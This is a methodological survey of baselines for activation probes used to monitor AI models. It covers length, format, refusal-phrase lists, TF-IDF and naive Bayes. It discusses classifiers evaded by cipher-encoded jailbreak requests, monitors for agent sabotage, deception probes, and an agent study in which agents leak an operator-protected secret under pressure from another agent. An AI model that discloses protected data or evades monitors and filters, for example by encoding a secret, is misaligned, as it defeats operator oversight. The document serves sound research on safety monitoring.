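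The AUROC of length only measures whether one class tends to be longer than the other. If the unsafe texts are either very short or very long, length can have an AUROC of 0.5 and still predict the label well. The next step is therefore to train a small classifier, such as a shallow decision tree or a logistic regression on length, its square and its logarithm. The researcher then adds counts of punctuation marks, line breaks, digits and bullet points, and indicators for template markers such as "Answer:" or lettered options. The classifier uses the same training labels and data splits as the probe. Reporting the score before and after adding the format features shows how well length predicts the label alone and how much the format features add.

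A detector that already has a threshold needs a comparison at that threshold. Zhang and colleagues take the share of harmful requests that a safety classifier blocks and subtract the share of harmless requests it blocks. They compare this gap with that of the best length-only rule that blocks the same number of texts. For the classifier WildGuard on requests with the word order reversed, the gap was 0.44. The length rule reached 0.22 when it counted characters and 0.34 when it counted tokens, although the AUROC of length was almost the same in both units (0.654 and 0.663). Counting only characters would have made WildGuard's advantage over length look about twice as large.

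### Length against hallucination detectors

Some of the clearest results come from work on hallucination, where a model states something false. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tests hallucination detectors on three sets of factual questions, with GPT-4o mini judging which answers are wrong. It compares the detectors with the length of a single answer, the mean length of ten sampled answers, and the standard deviation of those ten lengths. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets.

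| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own answer) | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy (how much sampled answers differ in meaning) | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore (how much their internal vectors differ) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Mean length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Standard deviation of the ten lengths | 0.751 | 0.610 |

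EigenScore uses activations, though it isn't a trained probe. On Mistral it scored no better than the length of one answer. Its correlation with length was 0.826 on Llama and 0.894 on Mistral. These correlations don't prove that EigenScore only measures length, since a model's uncertainty could make its answers both longer and more varied. Semantic entropy beat all three length scores on both models, though on Mistral it beat mean length by only 0.019.

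The labels can favour length as well. Many earlier studies used ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and counted an answer as wrong if it shared too few words with a reference answer. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently failed this test whether or not they were true. On one question set with Mistral, a detector based on the effective rank of the internal vectors, which also correlates strongly with length, had an AUROC of 0.925 against ROUGE labels and 0.678 against the judge's labels. A length-only baseline would also look strong against ROUGE labels, so a researcher who finds a strong length baseline should check how the labels were made before attributing the problem to the probe.

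Wang and Li (2026), in *HalluCXR*, found an even stronger relation between length and error in medical answers. They asked six models that read images three questions about each of 856 chest X-rays, which gave 15,408 responses. Responses with an error averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without. Length had an AUROC of 0.782, and a logistic regression on length alone reached 0.843. Adding the model's stated confidence, the type of question and the complexity of the X-ray raised this only to 0.858. The gap between the two length-only scores is odd, because a logistic regression on length alone ranks responses in the same order as length does. The regression may have used a different subset of responses or extra terms for length.

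Part of the relation between length and errors comes from pooling different questions. Yes-or-no questions led to short answers with fewer errors, while requests for a diagnosis led to long answers that nearly always contained an error. Within each type of question, the AUROC of length was 0.789 for diagnoses, 0.645 for open descriptions and 0.449 for yes-or-no questions. Another part comes from the labels, which were made by matching keywords against the X-ray's recorded findings. A longer answer names more findings, so it has more chances to name a wrong one. This effect is partly real, and the automatic labels agreed well with 250 human annotations. Still, a safety data set that combines several templates or sources needs a length baseline for each one as well as for the whole set.

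Length also carries over poorly to new data. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, had eight models answer 1,171 problems eight times each and graded the answers by exact match, which removes most of the length bias from the labels. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, shorter responses were more often correct, and length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929. On four other benchmarks taken together, the AUROC was lower for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. It also depended heavily on answer format, ranging from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended maths and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple choice. A probe that relies on length will probably lose accuracy in the same way, so researchers should test both the probe and the length baseline on a second source.

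### Matching, banding and regression

*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) describes a detector that didn't track length even though length predicted the label. The detector is a score that attention heads assign to fair and unfair answers. In the data used to select the heads, length predicted the fairness label with an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.996. In a follow-up experiment, the score had a correlation of −0.758 with length, but this came from pooling groups of answers that had different prompts and mean lengths that differed by a factor of about 38. The researchers had predicted that the heads would track length, but they rejected that idea after comparing answers within each group.

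Researchers have three common ways to separate length from the label. *Matching* selects safe and unsafe examples of similar length. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drew the same number of chat messages for each bin, which left 1,076 examples per class. *Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) uses pairs of exactly equal length to test probes that predict how many separate claims a sentence makes. Counting tokens had beaten two of the three probes on the full data, but the probes could still distinguish texts of equal length, which token counting can't do.

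Matching classes by length fails when their lengths hardly overlap, because few examples remain. It can also leave an unusual sample, since chat messages as long as exam questions aren't typical. Texts with the same character count may still differ in token count, and texts matched on both may still differ in layout.

*Banding* keeps all the examples and shuffles labels only among texts of similar length. The shuffled scores then include the effect of length, except for differences within a band. Zhang and colleagues used this control to study whether two safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, represent harmfulness internally when requests are disguised with ciphers or odd characters. They trained a probe on plain-text JailbreakBench requests and tested it on the same requests in 19 encodings. They shuffled only the test labels, because probes trained on shuffled labels scored so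 close to 0.5 on the encoded requests that the null distribution was too narrow.

With unrestricted shuffling, 17 encodings gave a significant result for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. Shuffling within ten length bands reduced these to 6 and 7, respectively. Many of the lost results were probably false positives. The general-purpose models that the classifiers descend from couldn't decode 12 and 14 of the encodings, so the classifiers probably couldn't either. Yet unrestricted shuffling gave significant results on at least 10 and 7 of those encodings, and banding reduced these to 1 and 3.

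The remaining false positives show that banding doesn't control for other surface cues. One, from a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet, had the smallest p-value possible with 200 shuffles and stayed significant with 5, 10 or 20 bands. Band width is a compromise, because wide bands still contain differences in length and narrow ones contain few examples to shuffle. A band with only one class contributes nothing. Banding doesn't change the probe's own AUROC, so researchers should report the mean of the banded scores beside it.

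*Regression* subtracts the part of the score that length predicts:

adjusted score = score − (a + b·length),

where a and b come from a least-squares fit on training examples. This can remove real signal. Suppose length and the probe's score each have a standard deviation of 1 within each class, and each averages 2 higher for unsafe texts. Suppose also that the two are unrelated within a class, so the probe makes no use of length. Both have an AUROC of 0.92. Across the two classes together they still rise in parallel, so the fit gives b = 0.5. The subtraction halves the gap between the classes and adds noise, and the probe's AUROC falls to 0.74.

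Estimating b within each class avoids this error, because b is then zero. But detailed instructions for causing harm may be both longer and more dangerous than vague ones. Length and harm would then be correlated even among unsafe texts, and no regression could show which one the probe detects.

Althoubi used a rank-based version of this correction. The number of hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.807. Regressing out length lowered this to 0.474, but dividing the count by length instead gave 0.611, so the conclusion depends partly on how length is corrected for. For Gemma 3 12B, the regression lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, far below chance, probably because many answers had the same hedge count, often zero. Subtracting a multiple of length from tied scores ranks them by length in reverse, which puts length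 back into the score.

A related method removes a length direction from the activations before training the probe. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) applies it to probes for specious research methods, trained in one subject area and tested in another. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.81 over all areas, but it ranged from 0.49 to 0.94 by area because the templates differed in length. Removing the direction lowered the probes' average AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79. The lost 0.13 may include real signal that lay along the same direction, and the remaining 0.79 may include length information in other directions.

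### When the probe follows the format

Two sets of texts can have the same lengths and still differ in format. Devbunova studied this in probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, so the test prompts also have a rigid layout that the chat messages lack. Devbunova assembled four sets of prompts to separate context from format.

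| | Evaluation | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard benchmarks | Chat messages that another model rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free-form text | First lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of conversational reasoning | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats |

A standard probe on Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the benchmark questions and the original chat messages, classified 98.8% of the benchmark questions and none of the chat messages as evaluation. It also classified 94.5% of the chat messages rewritten in the benchmark layout as evaluation, but none of the MuTual lines. Length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the two training sets on length. When the chat messages were rewritten in a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout, the probe still classified nearly all of them as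 ordinary use, so it had apparently learned the layout. Results at other layers were almost identical.

Artefacts of rewriting can also hide a format effect. In some of the first rewrites, the rewriting model had filled in an answer, and the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation. Removing the answers raised the rate to 94–95%.

Devbunova then trained a second probe on all four sets, so that format no longer predicted the label. On held-out prompts, this paired probe classified 98.5% of the benchmark questions and all the MuTual lines as evaluation, but only 7.2% of the rewritten chat messages and none of the originals.

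The evidence against the standard probe is stronger than the evidence for the paired one. The standard probe had to classify two kinds of prompt it had never seen, while the paired probe trained on all four kinds and could have succeeded by learning to recognise each source. Devbunova describes the MuTual lines as an approximation, and the opening line of a dialogue contains little that marks it as a test. MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts, because the length matching covered only the two sets used for the standard probe. Both probes classified every prompt from two public safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use, although researchers wrote those prompts to test models. The study covers one model and only linear probes. A stronger test of the paired probe would use some benchmarks and chat collections for training and others for testing, with both formats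 and both contexts in each set.

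## Hand-written exact-phrase checks

A phrase check flags a text when it contains, or lacks, exact strings that a person has chosen. It is the simplest baseline that uses a text's wording, which length and layout baselines ignore. In the earlier refusal example, a search for "sorry" reproduced every label. An hour's work on a list of phrases can show that a data set's labels are this easy to predict before anyone trains a probe.

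### Building the check

A careless phrase list makes any probe look good by comparison, so the researcher should write the list to beat the probe. The researcher first splits the data and reads only training examples, perhaps fifty from each class, then writes down strings that seem typical of one class and counts how many training texts of each class contain them. Strings typical of the opposite class also help. When the probe detects refusals, for example, a reply that contains "Step 1:" has probably complied. Published lists are a reasonable start, but refusals differ between products. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a framework for testing applications built on language models, recommends phrases tailored to the application.

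The researcher then has to decide what counts as a match. The same phrase can appear with different capitalisation, spacing, line breaks and apostrophes. A list typed with straight apostrophes will miss every "can't" that a model wrote with a curly one, so the researcher needs to normalise the text and the list in the same way.

Substring matching finds a phrase even inside a longer word, such as "unable" in "tunable". The substring rule in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) counts "books" and "leafy" as matches for "book" and "leaf". Word-boundary matching avoids this but also rejects inflected forms that the researcher may want. Ignoring case can also cause false matches. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) tested automatically generated rules for detecting attacks in web logs, and 4 of 800 checks against harmless log lines gave false alarms because the pattern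 "/api/Users" matched "/api/users/me". For phrases of several words, the choice between substrings and word boundaries rarely matters.

A short version in pseudocode:

```
normalise(text):
    lowercase the text
    turn curly apostrophes into straight ones
    turn each run of spaces and line breaks into one space
    return the text

count_matches(text, phrases):
    text = normalise(text)
    n = 0
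    for each phrase in phrases:
        if normalise(phrase) occurs in text as whole words:
            n = n + 1
    return n

flag the text if count_matches(text, phrases) >= 1
```

A starting list for refusals could be:

- I can't help with
- I cannot help with
- I can't assist
- I'm unable to
- I won't provide
- I'm sorry, but

*Path Drift in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measures how often models refuse 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, using a similar list with lowercasing and word boundaries. Its list also includes the single word "sorry", which catches more refusals but also matches apologies that aren't refusals.

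The researcher saves a dated copy of the list before looking at any test example, because adding phrases to catch missed test examples would fit the check to the test set. In cross-validation, every example is a test example in some fold, so the researcher should write the list from texts outside the folds. The researcher also records the time spent, so that readers can judge whether the baseline received a serious effort. If the list took two hours and the probe took two weeks, a win for the probe would be less impressive.

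An exact-phrase check needs to be tested on real examples. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* builds its positive examples from each rule's first keyword, and acknowledges that this confirms only that the test program works.

### False hits and misses

Each of these invented replies would defeat the list above.

| Reply | Phrase check | What a reader would say |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry, but I have to warn you that this can damage the lock. Step 1: insert the tension wrench…" | Refusal | The model apologised and then complied |
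| "Here's your email: 'Dear Ms Park, I can't help with the school fair this year…'" | Refusal | The model wrote what the user asked for |
| "That's not something I'll write." | No refusal | The model refused in words that aren't on the list |
| "A pharmacist would be the right person to talk this over with." | No refusal | The model redirected the user and gave no answer |

A longer list would catch the third reply. Classifying the others requires a definition of refusal, and researchers define it differently. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, had a language model judge 7,376 replies under written criteria instead of using keywords. Their criteria count a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. They count a vague deflection as a refusal, along with a reply that stays on the harmful topic but leaves out the usable details. The judge in *Strategic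 Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) does not count a reply as a refusal if it declines the core request but still offers general advice on it. The two judges could therefore disagree about the same reply even if both applied their rules perfectly. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) labels refusal and unsafe compliance separately, so one reply can be positive for both.

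### How often refusal phrases agree with judges

Recent studies comparing refusal detectors with human or model judgments found anything from good agreement to almost none. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared phrase matching with the consensus of human annotators on responses to XSTest. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) did the same for HarmBench's 31 refusal strings, using 200 responses. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) compared an automatic refusal detector that checks only the start of a reply with a language model judge.

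| Detector | Compared with | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching (Joad and colleagues) | Human consensus | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| HarmBench's 31 strings (Quan and colleagues) | Human consensus | 77.5% | 0.54 |
| Opening of the reply, first test (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 52.2% | 0.22 |
| Opening of the reply, second test (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 30.6% | 0.05 |

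Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In Quan and colleagues' sample, humans labelled 94 of the 200 responses as refusals, and HarmBench's strings flagged about 57. Two unrelated labellers with those rates would agree 51% of the time, so the observed agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of 0.54.

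The errors in that sample were mostly misses. Precision was 93.0%, but the strings missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the wording was indirect. Khan and colleagues similarly attribute their low agreement to refusals phrased as redirection, which their detector missed. Their figures may exaggerate the problem, because hard cases may be over-represented among the replies judged by both the detector and the judge. The detector settled clear refusals on its own, and only about one in seven of the replies it had decided also went to the judge.

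A list can therefore produce few false hits and still miss many refusals. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) audited a list of words such as "cannot" and "no solution" on 4,500 outputs and found 4 false hits, but did not separately report how many refusals the list missed. A later version of the study replaced the list with a rubric that a language model helps to apply.

String matching is still defensible on some data. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses it to measure how often models refuse the harmless prompts in XSTest. The paper cites a 2025 check by Cao and colleagues in which string matching came close to the judgements of three annotators, and adds that anyone can reproduce a string match exactly, unlike a commercial model's classification. The method depends on models refusing in standard phrases, as most instruction-tuned models do. On a base model, string matching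 found refusals in 0.4% of cases, while Llama Guard 3 found them in 3.2%. WildGuard is more accurate than string matching even on XSTest, where it agreed with Joad and colleagues' annotators on 96.3% of responses, with a kappa of 0.93.

### Comparing a yes-or-no check with a probe

A phrase check gives a yes-or-no result, so it has one detection rate and one false positive rate. On Quan and colleagues' sample, HarmBench's strings caught 53 of 94 refusals and wrongly flagged 4 of 106 other responses, a detection rate of 56% at a false positive rate of 3.8%. A probe's AUROC summarizes its performance across all thresholds, so it isn't comparable with the accuracy of a phrase check.

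Computing an AUROC for the phrase check doesn't solve the problem. A yes-or-no detector has

AUROC = (1 + detection rate − false positive rate) / 2,

which is the same as its balanced accuracy. For HarmBench's strings this is 0.76. Suppose a probe on the same responses had an AUROC of 0.90, with scores that follow two normal distributions of equal spread. At a false positive rate of 3.8% it would catch 51% of refusals, slightly fewer than the strings. Its AUROC is much higher because it also performs well at looser thresholds, which the strings can't reach. A researcher who wants to know which detector is better at the strings' own operating point should set the probe's threshold to give the same false positive rate, preferably on separate safe examples, and compare detection rates.

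Alternatively, the researcher can score each text by counting how many phrases on the list it contains. Requiring one, two or three matches then gives three operating points and a more informative AUROC. Counting each phrase once, however often it occurs, limits the advantage of long texts. They can also subtract a point for each phrase typical of the opposite class. Learning a weight for each phrase from the labels would turn the check into a trained text classifier, which is a stronger baseline.

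Even with counts, strict false positive rates may be impossible to set. If 3.8% of safe texts have at least one match and none has two, the researcher can choose a false positive rate of 3.8% or zero, but nothing in between. Language models acting as monitors have the same problem when many texts get the same score. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which compares probes with text monitors for detecting sabotage by AI agents, reports that some monitors never raise an alarm at a 1% false positive rate. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a language model that judges requests against a written policy. The model's scores were so close to 1 that the threshold for a 1% false positive rate was within a hundred-millionth of 1, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run.

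Keyword rules fail easily when text is reworded or even respelled. Khan and colleagues found that simple changes, such as replacing letters with digits, cut the share of attacks their rules flagged from 38.7% to 0.4%. Beating a phrase list is therefore only a minimum requirement for a probe, since the list may have been too short. A probe that does worse than the list adds nothing on that data set.

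### Three ways a phrase gives the label away

When a phrase check scores close to the probe, the cause is often in how the researcher built the data.

Sometimes the labels themselves came from string matching, as in the "sorry" example, so the probe is graded on recovering the matching rule. If the labels in Quan and colleagues' sample had come from HarmBench's 31 strings, a probe that detected only those strings would have scored 100%. A probe that detected every real refusal and nothing else would have scored 77.5%, because its 41 correct detections of indirect refusals would have counted as false alarms.

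The labelling code shows whether the labels came from a phrase-matching rule. If the code isn't available, a phrase check with 100% accuracy strongly suggests that they did. The researcher can then have people label about a hundred texts by meaning and look at those where the human labels differ from the phrase check. If the probe's output usually matches the phrase check on those texts, the probe has learned the rule. To fix the labels, the researcher can have the texts relabelled by meaning, either by people or by a language model whose judgements people have checked. If relabelling everything costs too much, the test set is the priority, because errors there distort the score directly.

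When researchers instruct a model to misbehave, a probe can detect the instruction instead of the misbehavior. Suppose half the conversations in a data set begin with an instruction to answer dishonestly, and the other half ask for honesty. A probe that reads the whole conversation can score perfectly whether or not the model lied. A phrase check that searches only the replies won't reveal this, so the researcher should run it on everything the model processed, including the system prompt and the template.

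Activations at later tokens can still carry information about the instruction, so leaving the instruction's tokens out of the average isn't enough. A better design uses the same prompt for both classes and labels each conversation by what the model did. This requires a prompt under which the model misbehaves only some of the time. If no such prompt exists, the researcher can remove the instruction and rerun the model on the saved replies, but the activations then come from the model processing replies it might not have written without the instruction.

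The model may also announce the behaviour. For example, a model that reasons before answering might write "I'll pretend I don't know", and a probe on those tokens may detect that sentence rather than any wider sign of deception. To check for this, the researcher can search the answers and reasoning for such statements, read a sample for wordings the search missed, and score the probe separately on texts without such statements. To fix it, the researcher can take activations from before the statement or give both classes the same reply. Wu and Wei do the latter in two data sets of disguised requests, where every example ends with an identical refusal and only the hidden request differs.

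Statements like these are useful to a monitor in deployment, but a text monitor can catch them too. The case for the probe therefore depends on how well it works on texts where the model doesn't state what it is doing.

### A leak that a string search would catch

Raghav (2026), in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, tested whether a probe can tell that an AI agent is about to reveal a secret. The agent reads a configuration file and writes a status report. Its operator has told it never to share a protected value in one of the files, such as a deployment token. A second agent, played by another language model, asks for the value over a shared channel for up to twenty rounds. The first agent often refuses several times and then gives in. With the open model Qwen3-32B, this happened in 66 of the 152 development episodes in which the second agent asked for the value.

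Each secret is a random string, and a model call counts as a leak if its output contains the full string. The labels therefore come from matching text in the output, whereas the main probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Raghav scores only calls made after the agent has read the secret, up to and including the first leak. Since leaks tend to come in early rounds, he compares each call only with calls from the same scenario and round, so a rule based on the round number alone gets an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

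The probe was compared with several text-only baselines. One was a word-count classifier trained on the same labelled calls, with the secret masked. Another was Jev, a commercial language model, which estimated whether the next reply would reveal the secret. Jev had no training on these labels, and the secret was masked in its input too. One hand-written rule checked whether the latest input was the contents of the protected file. Another set of rules, used only for the second model, gpt-oss-20b, searched that model's reasoning for words connected with the secret. The table gives AUROCs.

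| Detector | Qwen3-32B, test | Qwen3-32B, development | gpt-oss-20b, development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last prompt token | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Word-count classifier | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Rule: the agent has just read the protected file | – | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Jev | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Keyword rules on the reasoning | – | – | 0.48 |

The keyword rules were easy to beat because the value almost never appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning before a leak. The rule about the file did much better, although it doesn't use any of the second agent's text. On the Qwen test episodes, the probe scored 0.02 higher than the word-count classifier (95% interval −0.01 to 0.05). Raghav concludes that most of the probe's advantage over Jev comes from training on labelled calls rather than from activations.

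At similar false-alarm rates, the probe caught 31 of 38 leaking calls and Jev caught 10. The probe flagged 5.5% of calls in episodes where the agent never gave in, and Jev flagged 4.8%. The word-count classifier nearly tied the probe in AUROC but caught fewer leaks at a strict threshold matched to the probe's flag rate, though 38 leaks are too few to measure that difference well.

Raghav's design deals with two of the giveaways fairly well. The operator's rule is the same whether or not the agent leaks, so the label can't be inferred from the instruction. When he replayed the leaking calls under a rule that permitted sharing, the median change in the probe's score was zero. To check for announcements, he removed test calls in which the agent had already agreed to share the value, and AUROC fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for Qwen and from 0.91 to 0.88 for a probe on gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. He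 used Jev to find those promises because a fixed keyword list had agreed poorly with a human reviewer.

The labels made by string matching still limit what the probe can be said to detect, because they mark that the agent wrote the value, whether or not the operator allowed it. In new episodes where sharing was allowed, the probe flagged 97% of disclosures made right after the agent had read the file, compared with 98% of forbidden disclosures at the same point. Further from a read, it flagged 33% of permitted disclosures and 61% of forbidden ones. So the probe mainly detects that a disclosure is coming, and only partly that the agent is breaking a rule.

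Raghav himself points out that an output filter would catch these leaks. A program that searches each output for the token would find every leak, since the same search defines the labels, and could block the message before delivery. The probe's remaining advantage on this data is that it warns of a leak before the model writes the output. That advantage is small because the probe is less accurate further ahead. Its AUROC on Qwen fell to 0.75 for predicting a leak one call earlier, and was 0.53 for predicting whether an episode would ever end in a leak.

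A probe would be more valuable for leaks that a string search misses, such as a token that the agent spells out letter by letter, encodes or describes in other words. Raghav didn't test such leaks. Testing them would require labels from people or a language model, because an exact match would label them all as safe.

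## Classifiers trained on the text alone

A text classifier learns from labelled examples which words go with which label and can combine thousands of weak cues, whereas a phrase check can use only the strings its author thought of. The classifier trains in seconds on an ordinary computer and often comes closer to a probe's performance than any hand-written rule does, as it did in Raghav's study of leaking agents.

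### Turning a text into numbers

The simplest text classifier turns each text into a list of counts, with one entry for every word in the training set's vocabulary. "How can I kill a Python process?" becomes a 1 for each of its seven words and a 0 for every other word. The list ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" produce the same list. Counting *n-grams*, sequences of n adjacent words, captures some of the word order, for example through word pairs like "kill a" and "Python process". The vocabulary then grows quickly, and in a small data set most pairs occur only once, so the classifier learns little from them.

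In raw counts, the largest numbers belong to words like "the" that appear everywhere. *TF-IDF* (term frequency–inverse document frequency) reduces the weight of words that occur in many texts. The version in scikit-learn, a widely used software library, gives word t in text d the value

tfidf(t, d) = tf(t, d) · (1 + ln((1 + N) / (1 + df(t)))),

where tf(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of training texts, and df(t) is the number of training texts that contain t. With 450 training prompts, the factor in brackets is 4.8 for a word that occurs in 9 of them and 1.4 for a word that occurs in 300. Tsatsos also replaces tf with 1 + ln(tf), so that a word used three times counts as 2.1 instead of 3. By default, the library then rescales each text's list to length 1. This removes most of the effect of text length, so a TF-IDF classifier doesn't make the length-only baseline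 redundant.

Although none of these steps uses the labels, the vocabulary and document counts should come from the training texts alone, so that nothing about the test texts reaches the classifier.

*Character n-grams* are short sequences of letters, typically three to five. A word count treats "poison" and "poisoning" as unrelated, but they share sequences such as "pois" and "ison". A classifier trained on character n-grams can therefore respond to a word that wasn't in its training data if the word shares sequences with words that were. It also handles misspellings better than a classifier trained on word counts.

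Logistic regression on these lists has the same form as a linear probe, but with one weight per word or sequence instead of one per activation coordinate. Since only the input differs, it is the natural text classifier to compare with a probe.

Naive Bayes is an older alternative that needs only counting. Its score is

ln(P(unsafe) / P(safe)) + Σ count(t) · ln(P(t | unsafe) / P(t | safe)),

where the sum runs over the words in the text. P(t | unsafe) is the share of t among all words in the unsafe training texts. In practice, researchers add 1 to every word's count, so that a word missing from one class doesn't produce a ratio of zero or infinity. Suppose "launder" occurs 20 times in 5,000 words of unsafe text and once in 5,000 words of safe text. The ratio is then 21/2, and each occurrence adds 2.35 to the score. The method is naive because it treats words as independent. "Social security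 number" counts as three separate pieces of evidence, although the words nearly always occur together. This makes the estimated probabilities too extreme but often does little harm to the ranking.

### Baselines on part of the input

Tsatsos traces the reasoning behind text baselines to Gururangan and colleagues' *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). In natural language inference, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. It was right about 67% of the time on SNLI, a standard data set, compared with about a third for guessing. Crowd workers had written the second sentences and often used a negation such as "nobody" for contradictions, so a system could score well without comparing the two sentences.

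A text baseline for a probe applies the same idea by withholding the activations, but here a high score is weaker evidence of a flaw in the data. Nobody can tell whether one sentence follows from another without reading both, so a classifier that scores well from only one of them must be exploiting a flaw. A harmful request is often harmful because of what its words say, so a word-count classifier that detects it may be using a legitimate cue.

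### The same labels, splits and tuning

The number of labels used to train a text classifier can by itself determine whether a probe outperforms it. Lee and Kondor trained TF-IDF classifiers for toxicity on increasing numbers of labelled chat messages. The AUROC was 0.668 with 25 labels, 0.740 with 100, 0.836 with 500, and 0.904 with all of the roughly 5,100 labels. A probe with an AUROC of 0.90 would clearly outperform the classifier trained on 25 labels but only about match the one trained on all of them.

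Lee and Kondor compare these figures with a probe that they trained on one model and moved to another without using any labels on the second. It scored 0.952, which they present as an advantage when labels are scarce. But the probe had learned from labelled texts on its original model. These labels describe the texts rather than the model, so a text classifier could use them too. It would also work unchanged alongside any new model, since it doesn't read activations. The probe should therefore be compared with the text classifier trained on all labels, which scored 0.904, about 0.05 lower.

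The kind of training example matters as much as the number. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), TF-IDF classifiers scored 0.976 to 0.987 AUROC on a broad test set but only 0.535 to 0.567 on a set of closely matched safe and unsafe texts. When the training data included matched pairs, they scored at least 0.865 on all four matched sets in the study. A researcher who trained the probe on matched pairs and the text classifier on broad data would have found a large margin between them that came from the difference in training data, not from the activations.

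Tsatsos fits both of his classifiers with scikit-learn's default penalty on large weights, which restrains the text classifier far more. After standardisation, an activation vector with 4,096 coordinates has a typical length of 64, whereas a TF-IDF vector has length 1. The text classifier therefore needs weights about 64 times as large to change the score by the same amount, and the penalty grows with the square of the weights. This may not have hurt the text classifier, because a strong penalty often helps when there are only a few hundred examples. Tuning each classifier's penalty separately, within the training folds, would show whether it did.

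Researchers should choose a text input as carefully as they choose a layer. Tsatsos tries four text inputs and reports the one with the best test score. This slightly favours the text, so his margins are conservative. When a probe's margin is small, researchers should choose the text input using training data instead.

### Stronger readers of the text

Word counts treat "How do I poison someone?" and "What would make a person fatally ill?" as almost unrelated. A *sentence embedding* is a single vector for a whole text, computed by a small language model trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. A logistic regression on embeddings can give the two questions similar scores even if only one type of wording appeared in its training data. *The Entanglement Wall* includes such a baseline, using the embedding model MiniLM. On one of the paper's matched sets, activations did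 slightly worse than the text baselines for all three models tested, though the intervals for the difference included zero.

A researcher can also train the same kind of probe on a smaller language model's activations for the same texts. If this probe predicts the label equally well, the original probe's margin over word counts comes from general language understanding. The result might still justify a monitor, but it wouldn't show anything specific to the monitored model. Both probes should use the same pooling method and search over layers.

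This baseline is especially useful when the label describes what the monitored model will do. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave six models the same prompts. On 100 mildly questionable requests, Llama 3.3 70B rejected the request's framing 77 times and Qwen3.7-Max 25 times, so the same prompts have different labels for different models. A linear probe on Llama's activations, recorded before it began to respond, predicted with a cross-validated accuracy of 0.87 which kind of response it would give.

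Some of the 0.87 may come from prompts that any reader would find provocative, and a smaller model's activations would show how much. Jalal-Kamali also added the probe's direction to the model's activations, which raised the rate of the behaviour from 0% to 86%. Removing the direction cut the natural rate by more than half, and a random direction of the same size had no effect. These results support the claim that the model uses the direction.

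### Data sets on which words do as well

Many probes for harmful requests are trained on one collection of malicious prompts and another of ordinary ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) combined seven malicious collections with four benign ones and held out 20% of each combination for testing. Probes on the last layer's activations at the last token exceeded 98% accuracy in every case. On the same splits, naive Bayes classifiers using counts of single words, word pairs or word triples scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%.

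The lowest of these figures is weaker than it looks because always answering "benign" would score about 83%. MaliciousInstruct, one of the malicious collections, has only 100 prompts, while the benign collections contributed up to 500 each. The two classifiers could also get nearly equal scores using different cues, so Wang and colleagues then altered the prompts' wording.

They also tested the probes on new collections, and the results were much worse. They trained the probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and one of two malicious collections. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained with BeaverTailsEval scored 99.5% on held-out prompts from the same sources, but detected only 29.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. With ForbiddenQuestions instead, the detection rates were 7.5% and 15.2%. Larger models didn't help, and on Llama 3.1 70B the ForbiddenQuestions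 probe detected only 0.5% of the requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench.

The results on Dolly, a new benign collection, suggest that these figures reflect a failure to rank harmful requests above harmless ones, not just a badly placed threshold. In six of the seven models, the probe trained with ForbiddenQuestions flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. One likely reason is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, AdvBench and HarmBench consist mostly of commands. A probe that learned to treat questions as malicious and commands as benign would fail in this way.

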